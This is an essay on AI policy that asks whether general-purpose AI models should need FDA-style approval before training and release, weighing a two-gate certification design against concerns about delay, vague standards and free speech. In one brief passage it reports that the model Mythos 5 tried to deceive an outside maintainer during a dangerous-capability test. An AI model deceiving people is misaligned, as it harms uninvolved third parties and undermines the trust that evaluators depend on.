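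A product may harm people who never used it. The elixir poisoned the people who drank it, but thalidomide also injured the children of women who took it. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had no connection with the test. Declining to use an AI model, unlike refusing a drug, does not protect a person from a stranger's model.

Drug law partly addresses this problem, since the 1962 amendments regulate trials as well as sales. AI tests may need similar rules. After the Mythos 5 incident, Britain's AI Security Institute paused its most dangerous cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and resumed most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

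### A design with two gates

One detailed proposal would have the regulator step in before training as well as before release. *Certified Safe* (2024) bases its design on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft, and either an existing agency or a new one could run it. It has four main steps:

1. The developer reports how much computing it plans to use for training. Any model above 10²⁶ operations, which no model had reached in mid-2024, needs certification.
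2. The developer applies for permission to train. It describes the model, the training data, the timetable, the safety measures and the security of its data centres. It also predicts what the model will be able to do at several points during training.
3. While the model trains, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one.
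4. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If the model passes, the regulator sets the conditions under which the developer may use or sell it.

A board of regulators and independent experts would make the main decisions. It would use the developer's predictions to help decide how much security a model needed during training. Suppose a developer predicts that its half-trained model will solve 40 to 50 per cent of a set of hacking problems, but the model solves 70 per cent. The regulator could pause the training until the developer had improved its security. A developer that overestimated its model's abilities would have to pay for security it did not need, so it would have good reason to predict accurately.

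The first gate deals with theft and other dangers that a review before release would come too late to prevent. The rules would also cover a company's internal use of a finished model, though *Certified Safe* admits that a company could secretly break them. The second gate has the same problem as any other approval system, because nobody yet has a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments for all of them.

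*Certified Safe* suggests that Congress might begin with approval before release and add the first gate later, when models become more attractive to thieves. The incidents of 2026 are a reason to reverse that order. A regulator can check the security of a data centre or test network with existing methods, but it still lacks a good test of how a model will behave after release.

### The case for approval

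The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) draws on a workshop of former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and other experts. The institute studies the social effects of AI and is often critical of large technology companies.

Its main argument is that requiring approval would shift the burden of proof to companies. Under most current American law, officials, journalists or victims must show that an AI system has caused harm, often long afterwards, and large companies can treat the resulting fines as a routine expense. A company also has the strongest reason to cooperate before it has sold anything. The institute also objects that red teaming lets companies choose their own methods and measures. An approval agency could make them justify those choices to someone outside the company.

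Even so, many of the workshop's participants answered "No, at least not in that exact form" when asked if the United States needed an FDA for AI. The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's approach suits particular uses of AI better than general-purpose models, because nobody can list in advance everything people will do with such a model. For general-purpose models, the institute suggests learning from financial regulators, who watch for failures that could spread through a whole system.

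### What would "effectiveness" mean?

Since 1962, drug makers have had to show that a drug does what its label claims. A general-purpose model has no comparable label, and its developer may make few specific claims that a regulator could test. The AI Now Institute nonetheless wants developers to prove benefits, because regulators who know only the risk cannot decide whether it is worth taking.

Review before release is easiest when an AI system has a specific use. If a company sells a system that selects job applicants, a regulator could check whether the people the system chose did better at work than those chosen in the usual way. The regulator could also check how the system treated the applicants it rejected, since they are affected by it but the employer decides whether to buy it.

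Regulators have less reason to require proof of usefulness for a general-purpose model than for a drug. Doctors can prescribe a worthless drug for years without noticing, but a programmer can usually find out within days whether a model writes code that works.

Customers cannot easily judge a model's safeguards, however, and other people may suffer if the safeguards fail. A regulator could require a developer to state how well its safeguards resist attack, then have independent testers check the claim. The British jailbreak times are already a rough measure of that resistance. The regulator would still have to consider benefits when a dangerous ability was also useful. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help engineers repair them and criminals exploit them.

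### Vague standards, delay and control over speech

Londoño argues that any government vetting of AI would probably lead to political favouritism and legal uncertainty. He points out that no public standard defined what made Fable too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough. But he concedes that an FDA-style process set up by Congress would protect companies better than the White House's current methods. His criticism is therefore a good argument for a precise law, though a bad law could leave the standard just as vague.

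Delay is a more serious problem. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-approval for AI models would slow innovation without improving safety* (2026) contrasts AI development cycles, which often last months, with safety reviews of new aircraft, which take five to nine years. Drug reviews also ran far past their deadlines for decades. If Anthropic kept releasing a new version of Mythos about every two months, at least two newer versions would be due before a 180-day review of one ended.

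The comparison with aircraft probably exaggerates the delay. Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the cost of approval comes from the experiments, not from the regulator's decision. Drug trials are slow because researchers must wait to see what happens to the patients. AI testers can run many tests at once, and in the two-gate design they would plan them during training. A regulator could also give small updates a shorter review. But none of this would help much if the regulator had too few staff to read the results.

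*White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy*, from the conservative think tank AEI, adds that preparing for a review is expensive. Drug rules burden small companies most, and AI rules could do the same. Requiring review only for models trained with very large amounts of computing power would exempt most newcomers, at least until training on that scale became cheap.

Critics also fear that officials would use approval to control what models say. The Chinese government already does this. The James Madison Institute warns that an American administration could begin with reasonable conditions and later use the same power to restrict speech. If courts treat a model's output as speech, requiring approval might count as "prior restraint", a requirement to get permission before speaking, which the First Amendment generally forbids.

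Congress could reduce the danger by limiting the grounds for refusal. The Cato Institute, commenting on another bill that relies on voluntary standards and private auditors, suggests rules that ignore a model's viewpoint and apply only to a short list of catastrophic harms. An approval law with the same limits would let the regulator refuse a model for helping people attack power stations, but not for criticising the president. Officials might still invent a technical reason to punish a company they disliked, so the company would need a quick way to appeal to a court.

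### Would the law produce better tests?

The hardest objection to answer is that regulators do not yet know how to test for the worst dangers. AEI argues that if developers cannot predict or eliminate their own models' errors, a government certificate would give the public a false sense of security. Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles to approval may be the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk and the difficulty of enforcing the rules.

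The AI Now Institute replies that drug testing was once poor too. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Merrell's file on thalidomide supports her argument, since companies had little reason to pay for controlled studies before the law required them.

But the law was only one cause of the improvement. Carpenter and Ezell stress that the FDA's standards developed alongside pharmacology, statistics and cancer research. In 1938 scientists already knew how to test a solvent on animals, so Congress only had to make companies do it. An AI law that demanded proof of good behaviour would require a test that nobody has invented. Developers might invent one, or they might produce paperwork that satisfied the regulator but showed little about the model.

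A regulator could avoid some of this by using its veto only for dangers it can already measure, such as weak safeguards or poor security. For other dangers, it could require developers to run the best tests available, report the results and disclose any incidents. Carpenter and Ezell think regulators could learn enough from lighter rules like these to make approval workable later. Drug regulation developed this way over most of a century, but they warn that the same approach might fail for AI because the first catastrophe could be hard to recover from.
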